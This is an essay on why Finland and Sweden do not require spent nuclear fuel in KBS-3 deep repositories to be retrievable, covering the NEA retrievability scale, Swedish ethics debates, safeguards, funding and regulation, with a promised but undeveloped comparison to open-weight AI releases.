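# Why Finland and Sweden do not require disposed spent fuel to be retrievable, and how this bears on open-weight AI releases

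## What final disposal, passive safety and retrievability mean

Finland and Sweden plan to bury the spent fuel from their nuclear power stations permanently, 400 to 500 metres down in hard, very old bedrock. Both use the same design, and neither now requires that anyone be able to take the fuel out again, even though it stays dangerous for longer than any institution has lasted. Their reasons also bear on publishing the weights (trained parameters) of an AI model, a newer step that nobody can take back, since anyone can then download, copy and run them.

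Retrievability is the ability in principle to recover waste packages after they have been placed in a repository. Sweden never required it, and Finland required it only from 1999 to 2008. Neither country made retrieval impossible. SKB, the Swedish company responsible for the waste, compared ways of dealing with spent fuel in *Choice of method* (2010) and listed as one advantage of burial that future generations can still retrieve the waste. *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011), a survey by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), lists Sweden as a country where neither law nor government asks for retrievability but the company builds it into the design anyway.

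### The KBS-3 design

Spent fuel is uranium fuel that has finished its use in a reactor. It still contains uranium, along with plutonium and other radioactive substances that formed while the reactor ran. Its radiation weakens with time, but some of its contents stay active for very long periods, as SKB's *Our methodology* explains. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) gives a target of at least 100,000 years of isolation for the Finnish repository. That is a round number, and the hazard has no fixed end date, but no state, company or archive has lasted even a tenth as long. For now, the Swedish fuel is in an interim store at Oskarshamn, and the Finnish fuel is in stores at the power stations.

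The design goes back to a Swedish law of 1977, which required reactor owners to show how and where the waste could be disposed of in an "absolutely safe" way before they could load fuel into a new reactor. They responded with a project called KBS, from the Swedish for nuclear fuel safety. Its first report, in 1977, covered the glassy waste left over from reprocessing, and its second, in 1978, covered burying the spent fuel itself. The third, in 1983, set out the method still known as KBS-3. SKB developed the method in close cooperation with Posiva, the Finnish waste company, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's page *Developing the first ever facility for the safe disposal of spent fuel*.

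The method starts with a canister about five metres long that weighs around 25 tons when full. Its copper shell is five centimetres thick, according to SKB's *Disposal method and its barriers*. The copper keeps water out, and an iron insert makes the canister strong enough to bear the loads underground. SKB says that copper corrodes very slowly in the chemical environment of the bedrock and that no radioactive substance can escape from an intact canister.

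Each canister goes into its own hole in the rock, surrounded by a ring of bentonite clay called the buffer. The clay absorbs groundwater and swells, closing the gap between the copper and the rock. Water can then barely flow past the canister, and the clay also cushions it against small movements of the rock. Once a tunnel has all its canisters, workers pack it with more clay or a similar material, called backfill, so that the tunnel does not become a channel for water. The rock, which is the last barrier, keeps the fuel away from people and events on the surface and keeps the groundwater chemistry stable. The copper's slow corrosion depends on that stable chemistry, so the barriers are not fully independent of one another.

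In *The barriers in the KBS 3 repository in Forsmark* (2016), SKB states that every barrier should work without human intervention or any artificial supply of matter or energy, a principle known as passive safety. Guards, instruments and inspectors may remain at the site after closure, but the repository has to stay safe once they are gone.

The Swedish repository, at Forsmark on the Baltic coast, is to take about 12,000 tonnes of fuel in more than 6,000 canisters. SKB's *The Spent Fuel Repository* describes over 60 kilometres of tunnels at a depth of about 500 metres, which should reach their full extent in the 2080s. Finland's repository, Onkalo, on the island of Olkiluoto, is to take about half as much, with 6,500 tonnes of uranium in roughly 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

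Sweden broke ground on its repository in January 2025, but Finland is further along. *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that Posiva started boring the first deposition hole for actual use in August 2026. On 22 October, the government granted the operating licence, the first in the world for a repository of this kind. The Finnish radiation safety authority, STUK, must still inspect the facility before Posiva may put any fuel in it, and Posiva has given no detailed schedule for starting. It plans to place at most 60 canisters a year and expects to continue into the 2120s. The repository will then be closed by backfilling and sealing all tunnels and shafts up to the surface, after which responsibility for the fuel passes to the Finnish state.

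### Storage, disposal and three similar words

The Joint Convention, the main treaty on the safety of spent fuel and radioactive waste, distinguishes storage from disposal by intention. Storage means holding the material with the intention of retrieving it, and disposal means placing it in a repository without that intention. Spent fuel can therefore count as disposed of even if it would be easy to retrieve. Finland and Sweden usually use the term "final disposal", in which "final" adds little beyond emphasis. However, the NEA noted in 2011 that both countries had moved away from the name "final repository" so as not to seem to rule out monitoring or retrieval.

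Storage also needs people to guard and maintain the site and to renew the containers and eventually the building. SKB dismissed monitored storage as a permanent solution because it would pass responsibility to future generations and could not meet the requirements for long-term safety.

People debating retrieval have often used the same words to mean different things, and the NEA tried to clarify the terms in a project that ran from 2007 to 2011. Participants came from 15 countries, the IAEA and the European Commission. They sent a questionnaire to the NEA's member countries in 2008 and held a conference in Reims in December 2010 with over 180 people, including regulators, social scientists and representatives of local communities. The aim was to describe the range of national positions without recommending one.

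The project uses "reversibility" to describe decisions. A programme is reversible to the extent that people can go back on earlier choices, such as the site, the design or whether to fill another tunnel, without disproportionate effort. A decision can be reversed without retrieving any waste, as when a government abandons a site before the first canister arrives. After the Reims discussions, the working group had the impression that people who ask for reversibility care more about keeping a say in the next decision than about undoing any particular one.

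Retrievability is the ability to take waste packages back out of a repository, and retrieval is the act of doing so. Retrieval can be uneventful. At WIPP, a deep repository for long-lived waste in the United States, operators have twice removed a package because of doubts about quality assurance, without anyone reversing the decision to dispose of waste there. After closure, retrieval would be more demanding because it would count as a new nuclear activity. It would need its own licence and new facilities to receive the retrieved waste, and it would pose its own radiation risks to workers.

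The NEA defines retrievability as an ability "in principle", but then adds that it implies making provisions for retrieval. These are different standards, and the difference matters for Finland and Sweden. Every geological repository meets the first standard, because the waste stays in a small, known volume and miners can dig, but a programme meets the second only if it has prepared for retrieval. The NEA itself calls geological disposal always reversible in principle. When we say that Sweden does not require retrievability, we mean that it does not require these provisions, and we can infer very little from that about whether someone could get the canisters out.

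### The retrievability scale

Because retrieval is a matter of degree, the NEA group drew up a six-stage scale that covers a waste package from storage to the distant future.

| Stage | Where the package is | How people could get it out | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In an interim store | Take it out, as the store's design intends | Run and guard the store |
| 2 | In its disposal cell underground, unsealed | Reverse the steps that put it there | Manage and monitor the cells and the facility |
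| 3 | In a sealed cell | Prepare the site underground, then remove the seal | Maintain the access tunnels |
| 4 | In a sealed zone with backfilled tunnels | Dig the tunnels out again | Guard the site and keep records; the zone itself needs no upkeep |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Dig new access from the surface and build facilities to support the work | Keep records and watch the site for as long as society can |
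| 6 | In the distant future, in a degrading package | Mine it | Nothing that safety depends on |

"Cell" is a generic term that in KBS-3 corresponds to the hole with its clay. Because the clay goes in with the canister, a KBS-3 canister spends little time in stage 2. The stages apply to individual packages, not the whole repository. At Onkalo, the earliest canisters could lie behind backfill for decades while crews are still placing new ones a few tunnels away.

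Further down the table, retrieval becomes harder and more expensive, and safety depends less on people. The same physical change often causes both. Backfill that keeps water from moving through a tunnel also blocks the machine that would fetch the canister. A shaft kept open for retrieval needs ventilation, maintenance and guards, and if war or bankruptcy drives the operators away, it stays open unattended.

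The trade-off is only partial, however. A long-lasting canister improves passive safety and also makes retrieval easier, because anyone who digs will find it sealed where the records place it, rather than finding contaminated clay. The NEA cites a Swiss safety analysis of a different repository design, in which complete containment is expected for 10,000 years or more, and considers the general conclusion valid for other designs too. Hard crystalline rock also makes retrieval easier, since tunnels in it largely support themselves, whereas salt slowly flows and closes around the waste. Two repositories at the same stage can therefore differ a good deal in how hard retrieval would be. The scale is qualitative and cannot show these differences. The group made it as an aid for discussions with the public and tried it out in France and Scotland.

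### Safety without counting on retrieval

The countries in the NEA project disagreed about whether to require retrievability, but they agreed that being able to retrieve the waste does not justify going ahead with a repository that the applicant has not convincingly shown to be passively safe. The NEA's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011), the short version of the findings, says regulators must license a closed repository as safe "without consideration of retrievability".

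The safety case is the documented argument and evidence that a facility meets its safety requirements, and it cannot rely on retrieval after closure. Suppose an applicant calculates that under some plausible groundwater conditions the canisters would corrode early and people living above the site in 20,000 years would receive too high a radiation dose. The applicant cannot reply that somebody would dig the canisters up before then. It has to improve the canister or the clay, find a better site, or give up.

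One good reason for being this strict is that retrieval could rescue a failing repository only if a future society still knew what was buried there, noticed the failure, could pay for the work and had somewhere better to put the waste. The NEA group thought remote monitoring was unlikely to give useful information about how a deep repository was evolving over the periods in question, so a failure might well go unnoticed. Another reason is that parties to the Joint Convention, which include every country with a major nuclear power programme, are legally required to protect people without relying on active control.

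Before closure, people are still at the repository, so a regulator may well insist that operators be able to pull back a damaged canister. Some national programmes require retrievability during operation for this purpose. The NEA found no programme that requires it after closure as a basic safety feature, even in the countries whose laws most favour retrievability.

This settles what a safety case may rely on. It leaves open whether to plan for retrieval as well, because a safety case can be wrong. The applicant and the regulator can only analyse the failures they have thought of, and the NEA group considered a retrieval capability most valuable for conditions that nobody had anticipated. On this view retrieval is a contingency plan, much like emergency preparedness at a plant whose owners do not expect an emergency. One can accept the safety case in full and still want the plan. One can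 also want it for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, for instance because later generations might find a use for the fuel. (If the present generation already intends to use it, the fuel belongs in storage.)

But preparing for retrieval has drawbacks, including for safety. Keeping tunnels open longer delays the point at which the repository is safe without human upkeep, and makes it more likely that a crisis will interrupt the work before anyone has sealed them. Measures that make the fuel easier for a future government to reach also help someone who wants the plutonium. The countries in the project therefore added a second condition, that provisions for retrieval must never interfere with long-term safety.

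Many policies are possible between the two conditions, and countries have chosen different ones. France and Switzerland require retrievability by law while a repository is operating, and Sweden leaves the matter to SKB. The NEA concluded only that every country should have a position. For KBS-3, whether retrievability is required seems to make little difference to what the builders put in the ground. The NEA's summary of the questionnaire replies records Finland as having a retrievability requirement and considering that the KBS-3 design met it without special measures. A requirement can still change who has to plan, test and pay for a retrieval that nobody intends to carry out.

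## The reasons argued in Sweden for and against planning retrieval

In 1987, KASAM, the council that advises the Swedish government on nuclear waste, held a seminar on how to act ethically under uncertainty. The seminar concluded that a repository should make "controls and corrective measures unnecessary", while "not making controls and corrective measures impossible". This conclusion, now called the KASAM principle, is an important starting point for the Swedish debate.

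In October 1999, KASAM and the IAEA held a four-day expert seminar on retrievability in Saltsjöbaden, near Stockholm. The IAEA published the papers and discussions as *Retrievability of high level waste and spent nuclear fuel* (2000). The seminar ended without a consensus, which the organisers had not sought. KASAM (2001) later told the government that the growing interest in retrieval came less from engineers and scientists than from the public, who did not accept that anyone could close a repository and walk away. Anne-Marie Thunberg, KASAM's member for ethics, had warned at the seminar that retrievability might become just a political concession to win public acceptance.

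### Two duties to later generations

Thunberg described how the principle came to combine two duties. Planners first saw their duty to later generations as protecting them. The people who had used the electricity should deal with the waste at their own expense and leave behind something that needed no attention. A sealed repository with no provision for retrieval fits that idea well. In 1986 and 1987, KASAM added that later generations should have the same "right to integrity, ethical freedom and responsibility" as the present one. They might know more, judge safety differently or want to use the fuel, and the present generation had no right to take away their options.

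Thunberg denied that the two duties were opposed and said that doing nothing would fail both. If the present generation leaves the fuel in a store and builds no repository, the next generation inherits the work and also has less freedom, because it has no repository it could choose to close. She concluded that later generations should get a repository designed for final closure and built in steps that people can reconsider along the way.

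The duties conflict over when to close the repository, because tunnels kept open in case people change their minds need upkeep. Jensen and Westerlind, who worked for Sweden's radiation protection institute and its nuclear inspectorate, showed that the duty to keep the choice open cannot be unlimited. If each generation must leave the decision on closure to the next, nobody ever closes the repository. KASAM likewise said in 2001 that only one generation can have the freedom to choose closure.

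This is a good argument against a permanently open repository, which is close to what a Dutch study presented at the seminar had recommended, but it doesn't count against a fixed waiting period. Jensen and Westerlind noted that SKB already planned to spend ten years evaluating a first batch of canisters before continuing.

Much also depends on how strictly one reads the principle. The 1987 wording, "not impossible", is a very weak condition, since every geological repository meets it. In 1999 Toverud and Wingefors, two officials of the inspectorate, restated the principle to say that we should not make monitoring and remedial action "unnecessarily difficult". This is more demanding, because a design that doubled the cost of retrieval without making the repository any safer would satisfy the 1987 wording but not theirs. However, neither version obliges anyone to make retrieval easier than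 it would be in a repository designed only for safety. Thunberg herself thought that the duty to leave people free hardly supported far-reaching conclusions about retrievability, although it did require planners to study retrieval.

The council has since drawn another conclusion from the same duty. In *Final salutations*, a presentation for the council, Bråkenhielm argued that later generations can decide for themselves only if the present one runs a thorough programme to preserve records, knowledge and memory of the repository. This seems right, because people who do not know the fuel is there cannot choose what to do with it, however easy it would be to lift out. Keeping records also leaves the barriers untouched, so it does not put the two duties in conflict as open tunnels do.

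### Why later generations might want the fuel back

KASAM's oldest reason for retrievability was that people make mistakes. Engineers understand a repository's many materials and components well but not completely, so it should be possible to repair the repository if it does not work as expected. SKB's answer is partly in the design. Olsson, Svemar and colleagues explain in *The Potential for Retrievability and Application of Monitoring within the KBS-3 Concept* that each barrier has several safety functions, so that the decline of one does not substantially weaken the whole system. This deals with a bad weld or a poorly packed hole, but it helps less if several barriers depend on the same mistaken assumption, such as one about the chemistry of the groundwater.

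The harder question at Saltsjöbaden was how anyone would discover a mistake. Timo Äikäs, a Finnish participant, asked on what grounds people would decide to retrieve fuel from a closed repository and who would take the initiative. Wingefors expected evidence of a mistake to come from laboratories around the world rather than from instruments in the repository.

I think this makes the argument from mistakes strongest before closure. During those decades people are on site, research is continuing and much of the repository is still within reach, so it makes sense to require the operator to be able to reverse its steps. The argument still applies after closure, because a chemist in 2150 could discover that copper corrodes faster than SKB believed without visiting Forsmark. But people would then need records, money and a new site, and a law about tunnel design would not provide them.

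The next reason is that spent fuel may become valuable. It still contains much energy, and KASAM also listed palladium, rhodium, technetium and rare earth metals that future industries might want. KASAM admitted that it was hard to see who would use the fuel in a country with no nuclear programme when uranium is very cheap and plutonium exports are limited. A participant named Bullen added that a future buyer would compare the costs of digging up the fuel and enriching fresh uranium, and that deep burial might have made the fuel too expensive to compete.

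This is a reason not to put the fuel beyond reach needlessly. It is a poor reason to require retrievability by law, because anyone who retrieves the fuel for profit can pay for the digging from the proceeds. If the fuel is not worth the cost of a mine, later generations lose little by leaving it where it is. A legal requirement would make the present generation subsidise a business that may never exist.

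KASAM reported that members of the public often expect science to find a better solution within 50 to 100 years and want to be able to benefit from it. Most of the experts at the seminar thought it very unlikely that anyone would take waste out of a repository that was working as expected just to put it in another. One participant said that people had practically never undone an acceptable decision at very high cost because an alternative had appeared, and that they would use the new method only for new waste.

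That seems plausible for a modest improvement, but standards change too. The IAEA has since said that a repository programme may need to respond to changes in basic safety standards and in social and political conditions. A repository could therefore become unacceptable even if nothing had gone wrong underground. This supports building in stages, with a review before each one. It cannot justify waiting for a better method, because every generation could give the same reason to wait. Thunberg replied that we have to act under uncertainty and cannot use it as an excuse for doing nothing.

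The final argument is that irrevocable decisions are wrong in themselves. KASAM put it that bluntly in its 2001 summary of Thunberg's paper, but Thunberg was more careful when she spoke in 1999. An audience member had objected that burning oil for electricity also binds future generations irreversibly, and asked whether her ethics meant that we should stop that first. She answered that every choice binds us in some way, and that we must be very careful when the consequences in the far future seem irreversible. Her position is easier to defend than a flat ban on irrevocable decisions, which would forbid most of what an industrial society does. Such a ban might also forbid decades of delay, since the lost time and expertise could not be recovered. Requiring extra care still allows a repository to be closed once people have examined it thoroughly. It also gives planners a reason to prefer the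 more reversible of two equally safe designs. Claes Thegerström of SKB similarly said that if two solutions protect people equally well, being able to retrieve the fuel is an advantage.

### Radiation, accidents and reliance on institutions

Jensen and Westerlind thought that people used the word "retrievability" mainly for its attractive side, the chance to change one's mind. Citing the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends radiation protection standards, they listed what else it could imply: radiation doses to workers, possible accidental releases, the need to set money aside for operating costs, and continued dependence on institutions for safety. These would burden later generations, which a repository is supposed to avoid.

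The reliance on institutions is the most serious of these. One speaker recalled a professor of ethics arguing that keeping access to the waste for a few hundred years would need permanent maintenance, and that no state, government or society had been stable over the past 100 to 300 years. The professor concluded that permanent access was no solution from an ethical point of view. The Dutch study had called the same problem a dilemma without any real solution.

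However, all four drawbacks apply to a repository that stays open. Right after Jensen and Westerlind's talk, a participant pointed out that many of these liabilities may not arise if people close the repository but can still remove the clay and recover the canisters. Jensen and Westerlind had said something similar. They considered KBS-3 compatible with retrieval at every stage, from the first hours after a canister goes down to thousands of years after closure, so a retrievability requirement would to some extent duplicate what Sweden already had.

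The reasons they list are therefore strong arguments against postponing closure and against any law that would make SKB postpone it, but much weaker arguments against designing the repository so that someone could get the fuel out later at considerable expense. They concluded that most people who ask for retrievability fear that the company is moving too fast towards a point of no return, and that making decisions in steps answers most of these worries.

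### Safeguards against diversion

A state could use the plutonium in spent fuel for nuclear weapons. The IAEA therefore applies safeguards, which are inspections and monitoring to verify that nobody diverts the material. Under states' safeguards agreements, these can end only when the material has been used up, diluted beyond use, or become "practicably irrecoverable". According to a paper by Fattah of the IAEA, a full repository could hold 20 to 2,000 tons of plutonium, about one ton for every hundred tons of uranium. At that ratio, the 12,000 tonnes of fuel meant for Forsmark would contain roughly 100 tonnes of plutonium.

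An IAEA advisory group decided in 1988 that spent fuel never counts as practicably irrecoverable, even after a repository is closed. The radiation that makes the fuel dangerous to handle also declines considerably over several decades, which makes the plutonium easier to extract. So a society that wants to honour the safeguards agreements has to keep watching the site. This is a problem for the KASAM principle, because a closed repository may make controls unnecessary for safety, but controls against diversion are still needed for as long as the agreements last.

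Johan Swahn, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, had worked on this conflict for years. In the early 1990s he wanted the fuel to be as inaccessible as possible, and he suggested more research on very deep boreholes, from which recovery would be far harder than from KBS-3. By 1999 he accepted a repository that was easy to reverse while it operated, provided that closing it made retrieval difficult. Surveillance would still be necessary after closure, but it would take fewer resources.

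Retrievability probably adds little to this burden for KBS-3. The IAEA would keep a closed KBS-3 repository under safeguards whether or not it counted as retrievable under Swedish law. The methods KASAM described are satellite or aerial monitoring, seismic listening and unannounced inspections of the surface, none of which involves checking the canisters. One participant at the seminar worried that even a small yearly cost would add up to a huge sum. Swahn replied that the monitoring would be part of a worldwide system, and that his concern was passing on the responsibility.

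The safeguards argument is much stronger as a reason to choose a different method. In 1993, Sweden's radiation protection institute told the government that deep boreholes would become a major alternative if ministers considered making the fuel irretrievable at least as important as making it safe. The government did not intervene, and Jensen and Westerlind took this to mean that it had no political objection to KBS-3.

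### Who would pay

Swedish reactor owners pay a fee on each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity into the Nuclear Waste Fund, which covers the later costs of disposal and dismantling the reactors. They also provide financial guarantees in case the fund proves too small. The idea is that the people who used the electricity pay for its waste. Olof Söderberg, who chaired the fund's board, asked at Saltsjöbaden whether this would still work if somebody decided to retrieve the fuel. He combined three possible dates for retrieval with three reasons for it, which gave nine scenarios. For a repository opening in 2020, as SKB then planned, the results were roughly as follows.

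| When retrieval happens | If the repository is not safe enough, or a better method exists | If the fuel has become valuable |
|---|---|---|
| After a ten-year trial, about 2030 | The reactor owners pay, from the fund and the guarantees | The owners could claim the profit, and perhaps a refund from the fund |
| After the last canister but before closure, about 2050 to 2060 | The owners are still legally responsible, but the fund is not designed for such a cost | The owners could claim the profit, but the fund has no surplus left to refund |
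| About 50 years after closure, around 2100 | The state pays, and so the taxpayers of the time | The profit would probably go to the state |

For the earliest scenario, SKB had estimated that taking out the first canisters, storing them, investigating another site and building a second repository after a delay of 25 years would cost 10.7 billion kronor. That was more than a fifth of the 48 billion then expected for the whole programme, including dismantling the reactors. The government had set the guarantees at about 7.7 billion kronor, and they also had to cover several other unlikely events. Söderberg nevertheless thought the system sound enough for an early retrieval, partly because a considerable part of the fund would still be unspent and earning interest.

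After the last canister is in place, most of the money is gone and only the owners' legal duty remains. Söderberg expected the owners to dispute that duty, especially if the government ordered a retrieval only because a better method had appeared. After closure, the state would presumably have declared that the companies had met their obligations and taken over the repository itself, so it could no longer call on the owners.

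Söderberg considered it morally defensible not to set aside money for retrieval. He argued that there had to be some limit to what the present generation paid for, and that it would be unreasonable to make it pay for situations that thorough study had shown to be very unlikely. People living in 2100 would have to judge for themselves whether retrieval was worth the cost. A speaker from the industry went further and said that even discussing retrieval funds suggested that the companies did not believe in their own repository.

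The argument from probability has a weakness, because the estimate that retrieval is very unlikely rests largely on the original assessment, and the main safety reason to retrieve the fuel would be that this assessment was wrong. If it were wrong, the people at risk would also have to pay for the retrieval, though they would never have used the electricity.

A better reason not to build up such a fund is that it would probably not survive. Söderberg accepted that the fund was only as stable as the society around it. Nils Rydell, who chaired the discussion, remarked that people were much more likely to break into the fund than into the repository, and others expected governments to spend the money on something more urgent.

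McCombie also had a more serious objection, that money for unlikely retrievals would not be available for other things. Jensen and Westerlind gave figures from another area of radiation protection that show how much more good the same money can do when used differently. After the Chernobyl accident, Sweden spent about 100 million dollars on measures that prevented perhaps one or a few fatal cancers. They estimated that the same sum would have prevented 100 if spent on reducing radon in homes, and 1,000 if spent on advice against excessive sunbathing. They added that parliament had wanted to spend the money this way, so the comparison does not show that the decision was wrong.

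Debates in the Swedish parliament suggest that retrieval before closure, which has the strongest case, may be less well funded than Söderberg thought. According to the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *Nuclear Waste State-of-the-Art Report 2017* (2017), the Centre Party objected in 1995 that guarantees were replacing the cash that reactor owners had paid into the fund to cover improbable events. In 2006, the Liberals pointed out that former reactor owners might go out of business before the repository closed. Green members wrote in 2013 that the fund was more than 30 billion kronor short of the cost of disposal, even without retrieval. These arguments came from politicians with positions on nuclear power.

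### The inspectorate's position and the question of a legal requirement

Toverud and Wingefors supported the KASAM principle on behalf of the inspectorate, but they wanted solid evidence that a design met both parts of it. They thought the repository might not perform as intended while it was operating, so they wanted the design to take retrieval into account. They also wanted SKB to develop retrieval methods and test them at full scale before it began a detailed investigation of a site, and they wanted a successful demonstration to be a condition for siting or construction. SKB was already planning an experiment in its underground laboratory at Äspö. They also said that nobody should retrieve a canister until there was a safe place to put it.

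The inspectorate set the limit that measures to help retrieval must not significantly impair long-term safety. A commenter speaking for SKB preferred to say that such measures must not stop the repository from meeting the safety criteria. If a design is far safer than the law requires, SKB's wording would let the company give up some of that margin to make access easier, but the inspectorate's wording might not.

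The inspectorate also worried about how people would interpret talk of retrieval. González, the IAEA's director for radiation and waste safety, had noted in an opening address that sceptics ask, "if disposal is so safe, why does it need to be retrievable?" Swedish environmental groups similarly complained that SKB could not promise both to keep people away from the fuel and to let them have it back, and that this double message destroyed the credibility of KBS-3. Toverud and Wingefors replied that a design could balance the two, but they advised people to discuss retrievability cautiously to avoid suggesting doubts about safety. For the same reason, the inspectorate refused to adopt SKB's term "deep storage", which might suggest that the repository was temporary.

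A member of the audience answered that it would be better to discuss retrievability openly than cautiously, and I agree. The inspectorate's first reason for wanting retrievability was that the repository might not perform as intended, which is a modest doubt about safety. The straightforward answer to the sceptics' question is that even a convincing safety case can be wrong. KASAM made this harder to say by asking, in its 2001 summary, that retrievability always be presented as unrelated to doubts about safety.

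The officials who wanted a demonstration did not want a legal requirement. The inspectorate, which was drafting its regulations at the time, had considered including retrievability and decided against it. Wingefors said that it would probably be difficult to demand retrievability from the industry, although the inspectorate could recommend it.

Jensen and Westerlind had also pointed out that a retrievability requirement could exclude deep boreholes, which both authorities regarded as the most reasonable alternative to KBS-3. Swedish environmental law obliged SKB to present alternatives, and SKB was spending considerable sums on studying this one. The requirement would look harmless because KBS-3 already met it, but it could have removed KBS-3's main competitor before anyone had compared the two on safety. When someone at the seminar asked who would eventually decide whether the repository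 should be retrievable, the inspectorate's speaker passed the question to SKB.

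## Sweden's rules and the licensing of the Forsmark repository

The nuclear inspectorate was drafting its regulations at the time of the Saltsjöbaden seminar and issued them in 2002 as SKIFS 2002:1. In 2008 it merged with the radiation protection institute to form the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM, from the Swedish Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten), which reissued the text as SSMFS 2008:21 (SSM, 2009). Stig Wingefors, who had spoken for the inspectorate at the seminar, co-signed the new version.

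### What the regulation asks for

SSMFS 2008:21 requires passive barriers to keep the repository safe after closure (section 2). There must be several barriers so that, as far as possible, a defect in one does not make the repository unsafe (section 7). The safety analysis must cover at least 10,000 years. None of the regulation's twelve sections requires SKB to make the fuel retrievable or forbids it from doing so.

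Retrieval comes up only in section 8, together with monitoring and measures that make the repository harder to enter. SKB may adopt any of these, but it must analyse the effect on safety and report it to SSM. In its general advice on how to comply, which is not binding, SSM also asks SKB to show that the measure has a "minor and negligible impact" on safety, or improves it, compared with the same repository without the measure. The advice covers retrieval both during operation and after closure, so SSM evidently had no objection in principle to preparing for either.

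The advice puts the burden of proof on whoever adds something to make retrieval easier. Suppose SKB wanted to line each deposition hole with a steel sleeve so that a crew could slide the canister out more easily. Steel corrodes, and the corrosion products might affect the clay, so SKB would have to show that the clay sealed the canister about as well as it would against bare rock. If it could not, the advice would count against the sleeve, even if nobody had shown that the sleeve did any harm. SKB has nothing to prove on this point if it leaves the holes unlined.

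This also settled the 1999 disagreement over whether SKB could give up some of a design's safety margin to make retrieval easier, in favour of the inspectorate's stricter view. The main safety criterion is in a companion regulation, SSMFS 2008:37, in which the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2009) limits the yearly risk of cancer or hereditary harm to one in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group. With SSM's conversion factor of 7.3 per cent per sievert, that is a dose of about 0.014 millisieverts a year. Even if a design's risk were a hundredth of that limit, SKB could not use the margin to make access easier, because under the advice to section 8 the design is compared with the same design without the measure. However, "negligible" has no numerical definition, so SSM would have to judge each case.

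The companion regulation has a similar rule, which requires SKB to design the repository primarily for its ability to protect people and the environment.

Both rules apply equally to measures that make the fuel harder to reach. An applicant who wanted to add obstacles around the canisters to keep people from the plutonium would have to report the effect on safety in the same way. SSM also asks for an analysis of what would happen if people left the repository open and stopped monitoring it. An applicant who proposed keeping tunnels open longer to allow retrieval would therefore already have had to analyse the main danger of doing so.

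The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, formerly KASAM, thought the rules went further than this. Its *Nuclear Waste State of the Art Report 2010* notes that the regulations assume surveillance and maintenance until closure, and concludes that retrievability must exist until then. This inference seems weak, because an operator can run the pumps and inspect the tunnels for decades without having any means of pulling a canister out of swollen clay.

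SSM can order waste to be retrieved from a working repository even without a law on retrievability. It did so in October 2022 at SFR, the repository for short-lived waste at Forsmark. Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten's *Föreläggande om återtag av feldeponerat S.14-avfall* (2022) orders SKB to remove every package of type S.14, which SKB had deposited wrongly, and prepare the waste to go back in. Getting a 25-ton canister out of its clay would be much more work.

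Newer rules do not seem to have changed any of this. When Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten (2018) amended SSMFS 2008:21, it rewrote section 1, on which facilities the regulation covers, and added section 1a, but left sections 2 and 8 unchanged. A new regulation on nuclear waste, SSMFS 2021:7, took effect in March 2022. According to Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten's guidance, it replaced much of one chapter in the general regulation on safety in nuclear facilities. A larger revision may be coming, because in 2025 a government inquiry proposed a single system for radioactive waste. In *Ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2025), its comments on the proposal, Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten noted that it would be writing new regulations in this area.

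### SKB's policy and the first 400 canisters

The regulations leave the choice to SKB, so the company's own policy matters a good deal. According to KASAM's 2001 description, SKB would do nothing to hinder retrieval needlessly, and nothing to make it easier if that impaired the repository's ability to meet the safety regulations. The first commitment goes slightly beyond the law, since section 8 would let SKB hinder retrieval needlessly as long as safety did not suffer.

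By 2007 SKB had turned this into a design requirement. In that year's research programme, which the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste quotes, SKB noted that it had no formal obligation to make canisters retrievable after closure. It still required its own design to allow retrieval before closure, provided that this did not compromise the repository's long-term performance. SKB wanted to be able to remove a single canister if something unforeseen happened while it was being placed, or a large number later in the operating period. It mentioned that people might come to prefer another method or want to use the fuel.

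A company's requirement is weaker than a legal one, because the company can drop it. The Council also questioned how much work SKB had done to support its requirement. SKB had freed a full-size canister from wet clay in its underground laboratory, but the Council saw no systematic plan for retrieval in different phases and from different parts of the repository. When SKB applied to build the encapsulation plant, where the fuel will go into its canisters, it listed the purposes of the whole project but did not include retrieval. The Council thought the design requirements should provide for retrieval more clearly, since in its view this followed from the KASAM principle. It acknowledged that neither it nor the regulators had objected before.

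Around 2000 SKB planned to build the repository in two stages, which would have given retrieval a much more definite role. In the first stage, starting around 2015 and lasting about five years, it would deposit some 400 canisters, a tenth of the fuel. After an evaluation, SKB would build the rest only if continuing was judged suitable and acceptable. SKB's *RD&D-Programme 98* (1998) described this as disposing of fuel in an initial stage while keeping other alternatives open.

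Olof Söderberg went further in a 1999 government report. He wrote that one could regard such a repository as interim storage that already met the requirements for final disposal and would become final disposal only when somebody decided to close it. This was probably the closest Sweden came to a retrievability requirement. If the evaluation could end in a "no", SKB had to be able to bring 400 canisters back up or accept leaving them where they were.

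The dates soon slipped. SKB's *RD&D-Programme 2001* (2001) set initial operation for 2015 and regular operation for the early 2020s, and SKB's *RD&D-Programme 2004* (2004) moved these to 2017 and about 2023. By the time of SKB's *RD&D Programme 2010* (2010), the company had chosen Forsmark and was finishing its licence applications. SKB still called the facility a "deep repository" in 2001 and 2004, a term KASAM took to imply that people could retrieve the fuel, but called it a "final repository" in the applications.

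The 400-canister stage does not appear in the sequence that SKB now describes. SKB must submit an updated safety assessment to SSM before construction, before trial operation, before routine operation, and again before decommissioning and closure. Trial operation takes the place of the old first stage, but SKB's description gives it neither a number of canisters nor a pause for evaluation. (With 6,000 canisters now planned, 400 would be about 7 per cent of the total.)

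SSM reviews radiation safety, and SKB needs its approval to continue. The old evaluation also covered whether continuing would be acceptable. A repository could pass the safety review and still be unacceptable, for instance if a better method had appeared or the public had turned against it. Without a planned pause, someone would have to raise such an objection while SKB was already depositing canisters every week or so.

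### The application and the copper canister

SKB applied for its licences in 2011. The Land and Environment Court at Nacka examined the project under the Environmental Code, and SSM examined it under the Nuclear Activities Act. The government had the final decision. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Construction of Sweden's used fuel repository begins*, the court held its main hearing in 2017 and gave the government its opinion in 2018.

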